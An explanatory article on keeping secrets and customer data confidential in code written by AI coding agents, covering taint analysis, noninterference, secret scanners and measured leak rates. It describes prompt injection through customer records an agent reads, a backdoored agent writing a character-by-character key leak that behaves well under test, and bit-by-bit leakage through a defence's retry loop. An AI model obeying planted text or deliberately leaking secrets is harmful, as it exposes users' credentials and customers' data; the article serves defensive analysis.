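# Confidentiality and information flow in code written by AI agents

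## What does it mean for a program an agent wrote to keep data confidential?

A program keeps data confidential when only the people and systems entitled to the data can obtain it or work out anything about it. Agent-generated code is code written by a language-model agent, whether the agent runs it at once or a team keeps it as part of a larger system. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models, in which a language model plans the work and tools carry it out. Tools are functions that read files, run commands or send messages. A coding agent works inside a developer's editor and file system, which often contain passwords and customer records. Its context, the text the language model reads when producing its next output, can also contain private data.

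The usual safeguard is access control, which determines who may open a file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control restricts the release of information to a program but not what the program does with it afterwards. In *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, Smith gives the example of tax software that must read the user's financial data to fill in the return but also sends billing details to its vendor. The user can't easily tell whether the billing message contains some of that financial data. Agent-generated code often poses the same problem, because it needs secret data to do its job.

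### A small program and its policy

The script below, report.py, is an invented example of a routine job for a coding agent. It counts the customers who are more than 30 days late paying and sends the number to a company dashboard.

```
 1  import csv, logging, os, requests
 2  from settings import DASHBOARD
 3  key = os.environ["DASHBOARD_KEY"]
 4  rows = list(csv.DictReader(open("customers.csv")))
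 5  overdue = sum(int(r["days_late"]) > 30 for r in rows)
 6  request = {"headers": {"Authorization": "Bearer " + key},
 7             "json": {"overdue": overdue}}
 8  try:
 9      requests.post(DASHBOARD, **request).raise_for_status()
10  except requests.RequestException:
11      logging.error("post failed: %s", request)
12  print(rows[:3])
```

A source is a point where confidential data enters a program. This script has two, the dashboard key on line 3 and the customer records on line 4. A sink is a point where data leaves the program and someone can observe it. Line 9 sends a request over the network, line 11 writes to a log, and line 12 prints three sample rows, perhaps so the agent can check that the columns are correct. Anything the script prints goes back into the agent's context.

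Under the policy for report.py, the key and the count may go to the dashboard and nowhere else. Nothing else that comes from the key or the records may leave.

| Sink | What the policy allows | What the script sends |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard (line 9) | The key, in the header, and the count | The key and the count |
| Log (line 11) | Nothing from the key or the records | The key and the count, whenever the post fails |
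| Agent's context (line 12) | Nothing from the key or the records | Three complete customer records |

So the script breaks its policy twice, but nobody could tell that from its twelve lines alone, because they don't include the policy. Another company might let its agent see customer rows. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) divide security work into four steps: find out what a community needs, write the need down as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They consider only the verification purely mathematical.

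### Labels and their ordering

To check a policy mechanically, an inspector gives each piece of data a label that states who may observe it or how far to trust it. Most later work uses the ordering from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has a set of security classes and a relation between them, where A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. In the smallest useful case, the classes are public and secret. Data may stay in its own class or flow from public to secret, but it may not flow from secret to public.

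When a program computes a value from several others, the result takes the lowest label that all the inputs may flow to, which Denning calls the join. With two levels, the result is secret if any input is. The dictionary `request` is secret because it contains the key. Line 11 is a violation because the log is public.

Two levels are a little coarse for report.py. If the dashboard counts as secret because it may receive the key, then customer records may flow there too. In a richer example, Denning labels information with a set of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal, and lets it flow only to places that have at least those properties. For report.py the properties could be K for the key and C for customer data, which gives four labels: {}, {K}, {C} and {K, C}. The dashboard gets {K}, so raw records, labelled {C}, can no longer flow there.

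The count can't go to the dashboard either, because it derives from the records and so carries their label. Giving the dashboard {K, C} would let in the count, but also all the records. Releasing only the count requires a declassification, which is a deliberate, stated release of confidential information to a less restricted observer.

A label can be fixed, or it can change with its contents. A variable such as `request` can take on the label of whatever the program puts into it, but the log and the dashboard need fixed labels. Denning notes that if users' labels were not fixed, an unclassified user could raise his own clearance by reading top secret data. Similarly, writing a key to the log does not make the log a safe place for keys.

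### Explicit and implicit flow

An explicit flow passes data on by copying it or computing with it. These two lines, added to report.py, would send part of the key to the agent's context:

```python
hint = key[:4]
print(hint)
```

An implicit flow reveals information through the branch a program takes, without copying the data:

```python
if overdue > 100:
    print("busy month")
```

The words "busy month" are a constant that anyone may see, but whoever reads the output learns whether the count exceeds 100, even when the words don't appear. Denning made this point with a one-line conditional that sets b to 0 if a is 0. If b was not 0 to begin with, anyone who reads it afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

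Explicit and implicit flows differ in how the code is written, but they can reveal the same amount of information. Smith's example of an implicit flow is a conditional that sets a public variable to 0 if a secret number is even and to 1 if it is odd, which copies the last bit of the secret just as arithmetic would. Line 5 of report.py adds up the results of comparisons, which is an explicit flow from the records to the count. If the agent had written a loop with `if int(r["days_late"]) > 30: overdue += 1`, the count would have been the same but the flow would have been implicit.

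### Noninterference

Both sorts of flow fall under one definition. Goguen and Meseguer stated it for a system in which many users issue commands: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To put this in symbols, let w be any sequence of commands, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

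```
view(u, w) = view(u, purge(w))
```

The equation compares two runs of the system, one with G's activity and one without it. For a single program the secrets are inputs and not users, so later authors adapted the comparison. Smith gives a version for programs without randomness, in which the two runs start from memories that agree on everything public. Write pub(s) for the public part of an input s, and obs(P, s) for what a given observer sees when program P runs on s. P satisfies noninterference for that observer if, for all inputs s and t,

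```
pub(s) = pub(t)   implies   obs(P, s) = obs(P, t)
```

A program satisfies noninterference if changing its confidential inputs changes nothing the observer can see. We can test report.py with two customer files that differ only in the first customer's telephone number. Line 12 prints different text in the two runs, and the observer is the agent's context, where that text appears, so this one pair shows that report.py violates noninterference.

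One clean run doesn't establish that a script keeps data confidential. Suppose the inspector deletes line 12, runs the script once and finds nothing in the context. The script may still leak on a different file. If some customer's `days_late` field contains "n/a", the conversion on line 5 fails, and Python prints an error message that quotes the offending text, which then goes back to the agent. Even when a run does leak, the output may not reveal it. A script that prints 17 might contain `print(17)` or `print(overdue)`, and the outputs are identical on a day with seventeen late payers. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible executions, not of any one of them. More runs can find violations but can't rule them out. Even if a thousand pairs of runs agree, another pair may differ, and ruling that out requires a proof about the program text.

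Noninterference is stricter than most teams want. Even if line 11 logged only the words "post failed", someone reading the log could learn something about the key, because the dashboard rejects a wrong key and the line would then appear. With the right key, it would not appear unless something else went wrong. A sensible company would accept this leak, but it would have to write the exception into its policy, as it did with the count. For the dashboard itself, the comparison is between runs with the same key and the same count. The dashboard must receive the same request in those runs, however else the customer records differ.

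Smith's definition also applies only when both runs finish. A guarantee with this condition is called termination-insensitive, because it ignores what an observer learns from whether the program finishes. This may leak only a bit or so per run, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* how the leak can grow. They examined CaMeL, a defence for agents that tracks flows inside an interpreter but not in the ordinary retry loop around it. Whether the security check blocked an attempt reveals one bit about a secret, so an attacker who can cause retries learns another bit each time, until he has the whole secret.

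### Soundness, precision and the time of checking

An analysis is sound for a stated property if it misses no violation of that property. It is precise to the degree that it avoids reporting violations that cannot happen. A checker that rejects every program is sound but useless, so soundness and precision are only meaningful together. Soundness also depends on which property is stated. A tool that catches every explicit flow is sound for explicit flows, but it may still miss "busy month".

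Here is a harmless fragment that an imprecise checker would reject:

```python
note = key
note = "done"
print(note)
```

The key is gone by the time anything prints, but a checker that gives `note` a single label for the whole program will still report a leak. Goguen and Meseguer complained that the flow analyses of their day chained together every potential flow and left the analyst with many cases that could not actually occur. Better tools reduce the problem but can't eliminate it. Whether `if f(): print(key)` leaks depends on whether f ever returns true, and no algorithm can answer that for every f. An automatic analysis that always gives an answer therefore has to miss some real leaks or report some false ones.

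Information flows can be checked before a program runs (statically) or while it runs. Denning saw several advantages in certifying a program beforehand, including that it doesn't slow execution and that it prevents a leak that run-time checks can allow. Under run-time checks, a program that holds a confidential number x could deliberately commit x security violations, and its owner could then count them in the record of aborted operations. Denning also noted that certification covers only the flows specified in the program text, so a language that leaves array bounds unchecked can undermine it, and that a hardware fault can make a secure program insecure.

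Run-time checking can use the actual file the program opened and the values it read, but it can miss information that leaks through a branch the program doesn't take. In another example from Garby and colleagues, an attacker wants to know whether a bank balance exceeds some threshold. A variable called `rich` starts out true and public, and the program sets it to false only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the assignment never runs, so the monitor doesn't raise the label on `rich`, and a later line sends an email because `rich` is true. Static analysis can examine both branches and detect that the variable depends on the balance either way, but it also has to check branches that would never have run.

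### Three assumptions about the author

How much of this an inspector needs depends on who, or what, might have shaped the code.

Lines 11 and 12 look like the work of a careless agent rather than a malicious one, since logging a failed request and printing a few rows are ordinary debugging habits. Russo, Sabelfeld and Li, in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*, argue that implicit flows in nonmalicious code are often harmless because nobody has arranged them to leak a secret efficiently. They obtain strong guarantees for such code by analyzing explicit flows and searching the program's graph for certain patterns. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) studied security problems in JavaScript and found that lightweight taint analysis, which traces values from sources to sinks, was enough for most of them. Some privacy-related code did require tracking implicit flows in branches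 that ran, but they found no evidence that tracking the branches that did not run would have uncovered further problems. These results suggest that a simpler analysis may be enough to check report.py for careless leaks, but the JavaScript studied predates today's coding agents, and a model's mistakes may not resemble a programmer's.

The second possibility is an agent misled by prompt injection, which is text in data that a model reads and obeys as an instruction. Kim and colleagues class the attacker here as an external adversary, who cannot talk to the agent but can plant text where the agent will find it. They consider this attacker their most constrained, but also highly realistic. In report.py, planted text can reach the agent's context through line 12. If a customer types an instruction into the name field of a web form and his record is among the first three, the agent will read it,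 and the next version of the script may include a line he asked for. He can ask for an implicit flow as easily as an explicit one, so the findings about harmless code no longer apply.

Evidence about the context is more valuable in this case. If the inspector can establish that the agent had read nothing from outsiders when it wrote the program, the inspector can rule out injection by outsiders. Labels can record this information. Garby and colleagues label data as secret, untrusted, both or neither, and the labels spread with the data. Their noninterference theorem covers every program in the small language they designed, including code that a model generates on the spot, and requires no assumptions about what the model writes. With such a guarantee, the inspector doesn't have to guess whether an injection succeeded.

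An agent that intends to leak is the hardest of the three. One way to get such an agent is a backdoor that somebody has planted in the model, which Kim and colleagues regard as the gravest sort of attack but a less practical one, since it takes access to the agent's internals. A clean context is no reassurance now, and neither is a clean test run, because the program can behave well whenever it appears to be under test. The code may look like this:

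```python
for c in key:
    for d in string.printable:
        if c == d: print(d, end="")
```

Every character the loop prints comes from a public constant in Python's standard library, but together the characters spell out the key. Against this author, the inspector needs an analysis that is sound for both explicit and implicit flows. Even then, the inspector has to consider covert channels, which convey information through something not meant to carry it, such as a program's running time.

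An inspector can rarely tell from the file alone which assumption is right. Line 11 would look the same whether it was a slip, the result of a planted request or a deliberate leak meant to happen when the dashboard goes down. The inspector has to judge from what the agent had read, where the model came from and how much the secret is worth. An agent that has run report.py even once has three customer records in its context, and the customers may have typed that text themselves. The inspector can't safely assume that a leak in code the agent writes later in that session is mere carelessness, because the customers' text could contain a planted request.

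## How do secrets and user data escape through agent-written code?

Data can leave report.py through the network, the log and the output returned to the agent. Many programs also write files, and data can escape through those once someone shares them. The risk at each exit depends on who can read the data there. An agent can also leak data without running a program, through files that it and its tools leave behind. Such leaks account for much of what security firms have been able to count.

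### Network requests

Suppose someone asks the agent to put a map of late payers on the dashboard. The agent needs coordinates, so it adds this call to a loop over the late payers:

```python
requests.get("https://geocoder.example/find", params={"q": r["address"]})
```

The company that runs the geocoder receives each address. It may also be able to work out that these customers owe money, because the loop skips everyone who has paid on time. Encryption hides the addresses from the networks in between, but the geocoder's web server will probably record them, since servers routinely log requested URLs.

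A request can also go to the wrong place. Line 9 of report.py posts to the `DASHBOARD` address in the settings file. If planted text leads the agent to change that address, line 9 will send the key and the count to a stranger, and an inspector who reads only report.py won't see the change.

One defence is to restrict the destinations. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, has its own developers' agents work on remote machines that can connect only to an approved list of services. An injected instruction then can't make an agent send data to an arbitrary server. But the list doesn't restrict which data goes to the approved services. For report.py to work, the dashboard would have to be on the list, and the script could still post the whole customer file to it. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, would be on many such lists too, and anyone can read data pushed to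 a public repository there.

### Logs and error reports

Line 11 logs a dictionary with the key in it, which a careful reader would notice. The leak is harder to see in this variant:

```python
try:
    requests.get(DASHBOARD, params={"key": key}).raise_for_status()
except requests.RequestException as error:
    logging.error("request failed: %s", error)
```

The last line mentions only `error`, but when the dashboard rejects the request, the `requests` library includes the full URL, with the key, in its error message.

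More people can usually read a company's logs than can read its keys. These readers include engineers on call and perhaps an outside firm that stores the logs. Error-reporting services can collect even more data, because many record the values of a program's variables when it fails. In report.py, those variables include every customer record.

People copy error messages into chats and tickets. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 28% of the leaks inside companies in 2025 happened entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste keys to speed up troubleshooting. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, rated 57% of those incidents critical, compared with 44% of those found only in code.

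### Files and commits

An agent that is trying to debug a failed request might save it:

```python
json.dump(request, open("last_request.json", "w"))
```

The file contains the key, and at first only people with access to the machine can read it. But the agent may later run `git add -A`, which tells the version-control system Git to include every new or changed file in the next commit (a saved set of changes), except those on its ignore list. Once someone pushes that commit to a shared repository, the key is visible to everyone who can read the repository, or to anyone at all if the repository is public.

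Deleting the file afterwards doesn't help much, because Git keeps the earlier versions, so the owner has to revoke any exposed key. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and had an AI agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that had been removed in the next commit. The model declined to use the credentials, but an attacker's agent might use them. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an agent searched public GitHub, found an application's leaked secret and began pulling data from the victim's key store five minutes after the search started.

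Private repositories have fewer readers, but developers are less careful with them. GitGuardian found at least one secret written into the files of 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

Some of the files that leak come from the agent's tools and not from the program. Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, and the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". As GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains, Claude Code then saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project folder. If the developer approved a command with a password in it, the file might look like this invented example:

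```json
{"permissions": {"allow": [
  "Bash(DASHBOARD_KEY=blue-kettle python report.py)"
]}}
```

Claude Code sets Git to ignore this file, but only in the developer's personal Git configuration, so a colleague who clones the project doesn't get the protection. Even if an inspector proved that report.py never leaks its key, the key would still be in the settings file.

Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, also expose secrets. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them still worked when it found them. Popular setup guides show the key typed directly into the file, so a developer or agent that follows them will put it there.

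### Output that returns to the model

If report.py fails because the dashboard key is missing, an agent might investigate with this line:

```python
print(dict(os.environ))
```

Suppose an agent working on a dashboard prints every environment variable on the machine. These often include keys for services unrelated to the dashboard. The output enters the agent's context, and if an outside provider runs the model, the provider receives it too. The agent's software may also save the conversation to disk. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts and agent memory files that developers had committed to GitHub.

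An agent can read secrets without running a program, because its tools can open files directly. Microsoft (2026) found that the version of Claude Code for GitHub's automated jobs removed keys from the environment of shell commands but did not apply the same protection to its file-reading tool, so that tool could reach the job's keys. Anthropic has since fixed this. Knostic, a security vendor, suggests rules that deny agents access to `.env` files, where projects often keep their passwords, but concedes that the rules are not guaranteed to work.

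### Secrets the agent copies into the program

Once the key is in the context, the agent can type it into the next version of report.py. Line 3 then becomes:

```python
key = "blue-kettle"
```

An agent may do this innocently, for example to get the script to run on a machine where nobody has set the variable. But the new script is harder to analyze correctly, because line 3 used to be a source and now only assigns a constant, which an analysis normally treats as public.

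The script may even satisfy noninterference with respect to the key, because the key is no longer an input. It could print the key on every run, and comparing the runs would show no difference in output.

The flow happened earlier, when the agent wrote the program. To catch it, the comparison has to treat the agent's context as the input and the program text as the output. Write A(c) for the program that the agent writes in context c, and leave aside the randomness in how a model picks its words. For someone who can read the code but isn't entitled to the secrets, the condition is that, for all contexts c and d,

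```
pub(c) = pub(d)   implies   A(c) = A(d)
```

If changing the dashboard key in the context changes the text of report.py, the agent has put information about the key into the script. Nobody can test every pair of contexts, and even a single pair can be hard to interpret because a model's output varies from run to run with the same context.

In practice the inspector needs two simpler kinds of evidence: a check of the text for secrets, and a record of what the agent had read before it wrote the program. If the record is complete and doesn't contain the key, the agent can't have copied the key from its context. If the record does contain the key, the inspector can search for the exact string `blue-kettle` in everything the agent wrote, though this will miss a key that the agent has split in two or encoded. Some systems also label the code itself according to what the agent had read.

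Customer data can get into the text in the same way. An agent that has seen the three rows from line 12 might use them when it writes a test:

```python
def test_overdue():
    rows = [{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "phone": "555-0134", "days_late": "41"}]
    assert count_overdue(rows) == 1
```

This is a good test, but if Ana Ruiz is a real customer, everyone who can read the repository now has her telephone number and knows that she is 41 days late. Her name is invented for this example, but an inspector couldn't tell from the test file alone whether the agent had invented the name or used a real customer's.

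### How secret scanners work

Checking text for secrets is the job of a secret scanner. The simplest kind looks for the formats that particular services use for their keys. If the dashboard issued keys made of `dk_live_` and 32 hexadecimal digits, one regular expression would find them:

```python
re.findall(r"dk_live_[0-9a-f]{32}", text)
```

A detection rule for a specific service rarely raises a false alarm, but someone has to write one for every service and keep up with new services. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for the AI company DeepSeek on public GitHub in 2025 and cites them as an example of what leaks before protection catches up with a new provider. It added 105 such detectors during the year. Even so, rules for specific services accounted for only 55.4% of the secrets it found.

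For the rest, a scanner has to guess from the look of the string and the text around it. A common measure is entropy, which is high when the characters in a string are varied. If p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, the entropy in bits per character is

```
H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)
```

A random string of 32 hexadecimal digits typically scores about 3.6. The password `blue-kettle` scores about 2.7, while `raise_for_status`, a harmless function name on line 9 of report.py, scores 3.2. A threshold low enough to catch the password would therefore also flag the function name and much other ordinary code.

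Scanners are poorly suited to finding secrets in approved commands. Cybernews quotes Apiiro's researchers as saying that a password typed after `mysql -p` is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". The researchers tried two popular free scanners on 1,122 settings files in which they had found at least one secret. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that gitleaks flagged 564 of the files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Only 300 files were flagged by both, so running the two together finds considerably more than running either alone. The true miss rate may be higher than 215 in 1,122, since the test included only files in which Apiiro had already found a secret.

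A scanner can also try a suspected key on the service it belongs to and confirm that it works, but the scanner may not be able to reach a private database, and many services offer no easy way to check. GitGuardian has about 1.3 million secrets it can't validate, and it rates 17,000 of them critical. A team that deals only with confirmed keys will leave those secrets in place.

### Measured leak rates

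The largest count is GitGuardian's annual one, which scanned public GitHub commits throughout 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew faster, by about 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell a little. The total includes leaks by people as well as by AI agents. Commits that credit Claude Code as co-author made up 0.4% of those GitGuardian scanned and 0.9% of the leaks.

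The leak rate for Claude Code commits was 3.2%, about twice the 1.5% for all public commits. This doesn't prove that the agent itself doubles the risk of a leak. From April 2025 onwards, the Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines, and a longer commit has more places for a key, so the rate per line may have been much the same. GitGuardian identifies AI-assisted commits by the credit line or by the account that made them, so a commit counts as human if the developer removes the credit. The credit also doesn't show whether the developer or the agent typed the key. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and push.

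The rate for Claude Code commits also changed considerably during the year, from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 in August to 13 by December, which was about the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but changes in the software around the model or in the people using it could also explain the decline. The monthly rates don't match the yearly figure. If 3.2% of the year's commits leaked a secret, the average was at least 32 per 1,000, which is higher than the worst month. GitGuardian presumably counted the two figures differently, so the decline is more certain than either exact figure.

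Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that between 1 and 3 November 2026, Apiiro examined 104,185 public GitHub copies of the settings file containing the approved commands. About 1.1% contained a secret. Press accounts put the number of affected repositories at either 1,105 or 1,994 because Apiiro reported results from both a narrow and a wider search.

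| What Apiiro searched | Secrets | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the settings file | 1,379, in 1,122 files | 1,105 (probably) |
| The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and chat transcripts | 2,539 | 1,994 |

The two totals differ by the further 1,160 secrets that InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mentions, although InfoQ wrongly reports the 1,122 files as 1,122 secrets. The 1,105 repositories are presumably the ones holding the 1,122 files, but this is inferred from how close the numbers are, given that a repository can hold more than one copy.

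Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, though one organization it warned confirmed that its key was live. GitGuardian tested credentials in a separate count, which covered everything people pushed from January 2025 to 7 November 2026, including files that are no longer visible. It found 31,088 credentials from these settings files, of which 5,343 worked when detected. Monthly leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why.

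People disagree about who put the files there. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates one. But GitGuardian checked about 3,000 of the leaked secrets and found every one in a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Claude also co-authored a commit that changed the file in 539 of Apiiro's 1,105 repositories. The agent seems to have helped publish many of the files.

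The same file also leaks through software packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security firm Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. In 33 of those, about one in 13, the file contained live credentials.

Agents also leave behind screenshots. Reviewers often want to see a program before and after a change, and agents that had to supply the screenshots put them in public GitHub repositories. Researchers at Glow Security found more than 13,000 of these screenshots from over 300 companies, some showing billing records, according to SC Media. Many of the companies didn't know, because the screenshots were on developers' personal accounts. A scanner that reads only text would also miss a customer's name in a screenshot. SC Media's short account, which relies on a TechRadar article, doesn't describe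 the search method, so it is hard to say how complete the count is.

All these firms sell security products, so they benefit when the problem looks large. Apiiro's *Secrets Security*, a product page, criticizes the kind of pattern-matching scanner that did badly in Apiiro's own test. The firms' counts may still be accurate, but outsiders can't easily check them because publishing the underlying data would expose the secrets again.

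None of these counts measures flows inside a running program. The agent or its tools left the settings files and screenshots behind, and someone wrote the keys into the text that was committed. Laboratory studies examine the generated programs themselves, but usually for security weaknesses in general. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on unfinished programs in four languages, based on ten scenarios from a standard list of dangerous weaknesses. Each model completed each scenario ten times, and the results were checked with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. The study found that repairing one weakness often introduced another, especially in input handling, so an inspector should check a program again after an agent has fixed a leak in it.

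Earlier research that they review found security weaknesses in nearly 30% of Python snippets from three coding assistants. That figure includes problems such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker run their own database commands, so it doesn't measure how often generated code logs a password or sends an address to a geocoder. The repository counts don't measure this either. A secret scanner would find no key in the original report.py, because line 11 writes the key to the log only when the script runs and the post fails.

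## How does taint analysis trace a secret from source to sink?

Static taint analysis can find the leak on line 11 without running the script. It marks the data from each source as tainted, works out which other values may derive from it, and reports every sink that any of these values can reach. Dynamic tools instead track the marks as the program runs. Most static tools follow only explicit flows, so they would miss the "busy month" flow.

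### The algorithm

A static tool first parses the program into a tree of statements and expressions. From the tree it builds a control-flow graph, with a node for each statement and an edge wherever one statement can run directly after another. In report.py, line 9 leads to line 12 if the post succeeds and to line 11 if it fails. The tool also builds a call graph, which records the functions that each call may run. The user or the tool's built-in rules identify the sources and sinks.

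At each node n the tool keeps a set of facts, such as "`key` carries the label K". A transfer rule f turns the facts that hold before a statement into the facts that hold after it:

```
IN(n)  = union of OUT(p), for every p with an edge to n
OUT(n) = f_n(IN(n))
```

The tool takes the union because a value may be tainted if it arrives tainted along any edge. It applies the rules repeatedly until no set changes. That always happens in the end, because there are only so many variables and labels, and the sets only grow from one round to the next. The repetition is needed for loops like this one:

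```python
note = ""
for attempt in range(2):
    print(note)
    note = key
```

On the first pass, `note` is clean when it reaches the `print`. The last line then taints it, and the loop returns to the `print`, so the second pass finds the leak. The third pass finds nothing new, so the tool stops.

These are the usual transfer rules:

| Statement | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
| `x = y` | `x` loses its old labels and takes those of `y` |
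| `x = y + z` | `x` takes the labels of both `y` and `z` |
| `x.f = y` | Field `f` of `x` takes the labels of `y`; the other fields keep theirs |
| `x = g(y)` | The parameter of `g` takes the labels of `y`, and `x` takes those of the value `g` returns |
| `x = redact(y)`, where `redact` is a sanitizer | `x` has no labels |

The rule for `y + z` is Denning's join. A sanitizer is an operation after which the tool treats data as safe. Here `redact` might replace a key with asterisks, but the tool relies on the user to have marked it correctly as a sanitizer, and would drop the label even if `redact` returned the key unchanged. CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, uses the term "barrier" for a sanitizer. GitHub's *Module CookieInjectionConfig*, a reference page for one of CodeQL's queries, defines a barrier as a node that the analysis removes from the data-flow graph.

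### The trace of report.py

With K for the key and C for customer data, the tool produces these facts:

| After line | Tainted data | Sink reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `key` {K} | |
| 4 | `key` {K}, `rows` {C} | |
| 5 | `key` {K}, `rows` {C}, `overdue` {C} | |
| 6–7 | As above, plus `request["headers"]` {K} and `request["json"]` {C} | |
| 9 | No change | Dashboard: K and C |
| 11 | No change | Log: K and C |
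| 12 | No change | Agent's context: C |

Each finding comes with a path that a reader can check. The key goes from line 3 into the header on line 6 and from there to the log on line 11. The customer rows go from line 4 straight to the `print` on line 12. The tool finds the leak on line 11 even if the post never fails, because the control-flow graph contains an edge for that failure.

Line 6 needs taint tracking because the string `"Bearer " + key` is not the same value as `key`, so plain data flow would lose the key there. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* distinguishes data flow, which follows a value only while it stays the same, from taint tracking, which also follows values computed from it.

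The tool also reports the key's flow to the dashboard, although the policy permits it. To accept that flow, the inspector has to add a rule that allows K to reach the `headers` argument of `requests.post` if the address is `settings.DASHBOARD`. The rule must name the destination, because a rule that allowed K in every `requests.post` call would also let the script send the key to any other address. The inspector also has to check the settings file, because it holds the dashboard's address.

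The report that C reaches the dashboard is harder to resolve, because the count, which is permitted there, carries the same label as the records. The inspector could list the calculation on line 5 as a sanitizer. That would clear the report for the dashboard, but it would also hide the count's flow to the log, which the policy forbids. The sanitizer therefore has to apply only to the dashboard.

### Summaries of functions

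Agents usually split longer programs into functions. Suppose the agent moves the logging into one:

```python
def report_failure(details):
    logging.error("post failed: %s", details)
```

A tool can analyze the function once and keep a summary, which is faster in large programs than analyzing the body again at every call. Here the summary would record that anything passed as `details` reaches the log. When the main program calls `report_failure(request)`, the tool looks up the summary and reports that the key reaches the log.

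A taint analyzer uses the summary of one function to infer the summaries of others. The documentation for Pyre, Meta's type checker, gives an example using Pysa, Pyre's taint analyzer for Python. One function returns data from a source, and a second returns the result of the first. In one round, Pysa infers that the first function returns tainted data. In the next, it uses that summary to infer the same about the second. Sink summaries like the one for `report_failure` spread from a function to its callers in the same way.

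A summary can lose detail, but it doesn't have to. Lecture slides from Lund University note that summaries can be as precise as copying the function's body into each call, provided the analysis is distributive. This means that the rule gives the same result whether it handles the facts together or one at a time:

```
f(A ∪ B) = f(A) ∪ f(B)
```

The rule for `x = y + z` qualifies because taint on either `y` or `z` is enough to taint `x`. A rule that treated a postcode and a birth date as secret only in combination would not qualify, since neither fact alone would produce the label.

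### Reachability in a graph

The distributive property is the basis of the IFDS (interprocedural, finite, distributive, subset) framework. *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) showed that every problem of this kind can be reduced to finding paths in a graph.

The analysis first joins the control-flow graphs of all the functions into one. Each call becomes two nodes, one for the call and one for the point where the program resumes. One edge leads from the call node into the called function, and another leads from that function's exit to the resumption node. A third edge goes directly from the call node to the resumption node, carrying the caller's local variables past the called function.

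Then they replace each node with D + 1 copies, where D is the number of possible facts. The extra copy stands for a fact called 0, which is always true. An edge runs from fact d at one statement to fact e at the next if d before the statement makes e true after it. For `x = y`, an edge runs from "`y` is tainted" to "`x` is tainted", but none runs from "`x` is tainted" to itself. A source is an edge from 0 to a new fact. A variable may be tainted at some point in the program if a path runs from 0 at the start to the copy of that point's node that stands for the variable being tainted.

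Some paths in this graph are impossible because they enter a function from one call site and return to another. Reps and colleagues exclude them by numbering each call site and treating the call as an opening bracket with that number and the return as a closing bracket with the same number. A path counts only if every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. Some brackets may remain open, since a leak can occur inside a function that has not yet returned.

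The algorithm keeps a list of newly found paths to extend. It records results in the form "if d holds when this function starts, e holds at this statement". When such a result reaches the function's exit, the algorithm adds a shortcut, called a summary edge, from the call to the point where the caller resumes. Later visits to the call use the shortcut instead of going through the function again.

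In the worst case the running time is proportional to E × D³, where E is the number of edges in the original graph. The number of nodes is easier to work out. For report.py, count seven statements (taking lines 6 and 7 as one and leaving out the imports and the `try` and `except` lines) and four variables, each of which can carry K or C. That gives D = 8 and

```
7 × (8 + 1) = 63 nodes
```

A program with ten times as many statements and variables has 70 × (80 + 1) = 5,670 nodes, or 90 times as many. In the worst case, the analysis takes about 10,000 times as long. But if the larger program consists of ten separate functions, each the size of report.py with its own local variables, the tool needs only about 630 nodes, because it doesn't have to track one function's variables inside another.

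Real programs in the 1995 experiments stayed well below the worst case. Reps and colleagues looked for variables that C programs might use before giving them a value, the same kind of problem as taint. Their largest program had 2,388 lines. The copying expanded its graph from 3,692 nodes to about 492,000, and the analysis took under seven seconds on a workstation with 32 MB of memory. Matching the brackets removed many reports in some programs. For one parser, the IFDS analysis reported 11 suspect uses, compared with 127 for an analysis that allowed every path. For the largest program the figures were 767 and 775, so the benefit depends heavily on how a program is written.

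### Context, field and flow sensitivity

An analysis is context-sensitive if it keeps different calls to the same function apart. Suppose `same` is a function that returns its argument:

```python
a = same(key)
print(same("done"))
```

A context-insensitive analysis merges the two calls to `same`, treats the key as a possible return value of both, and reports the `print`. The bracket matching in IFDS avoids this.

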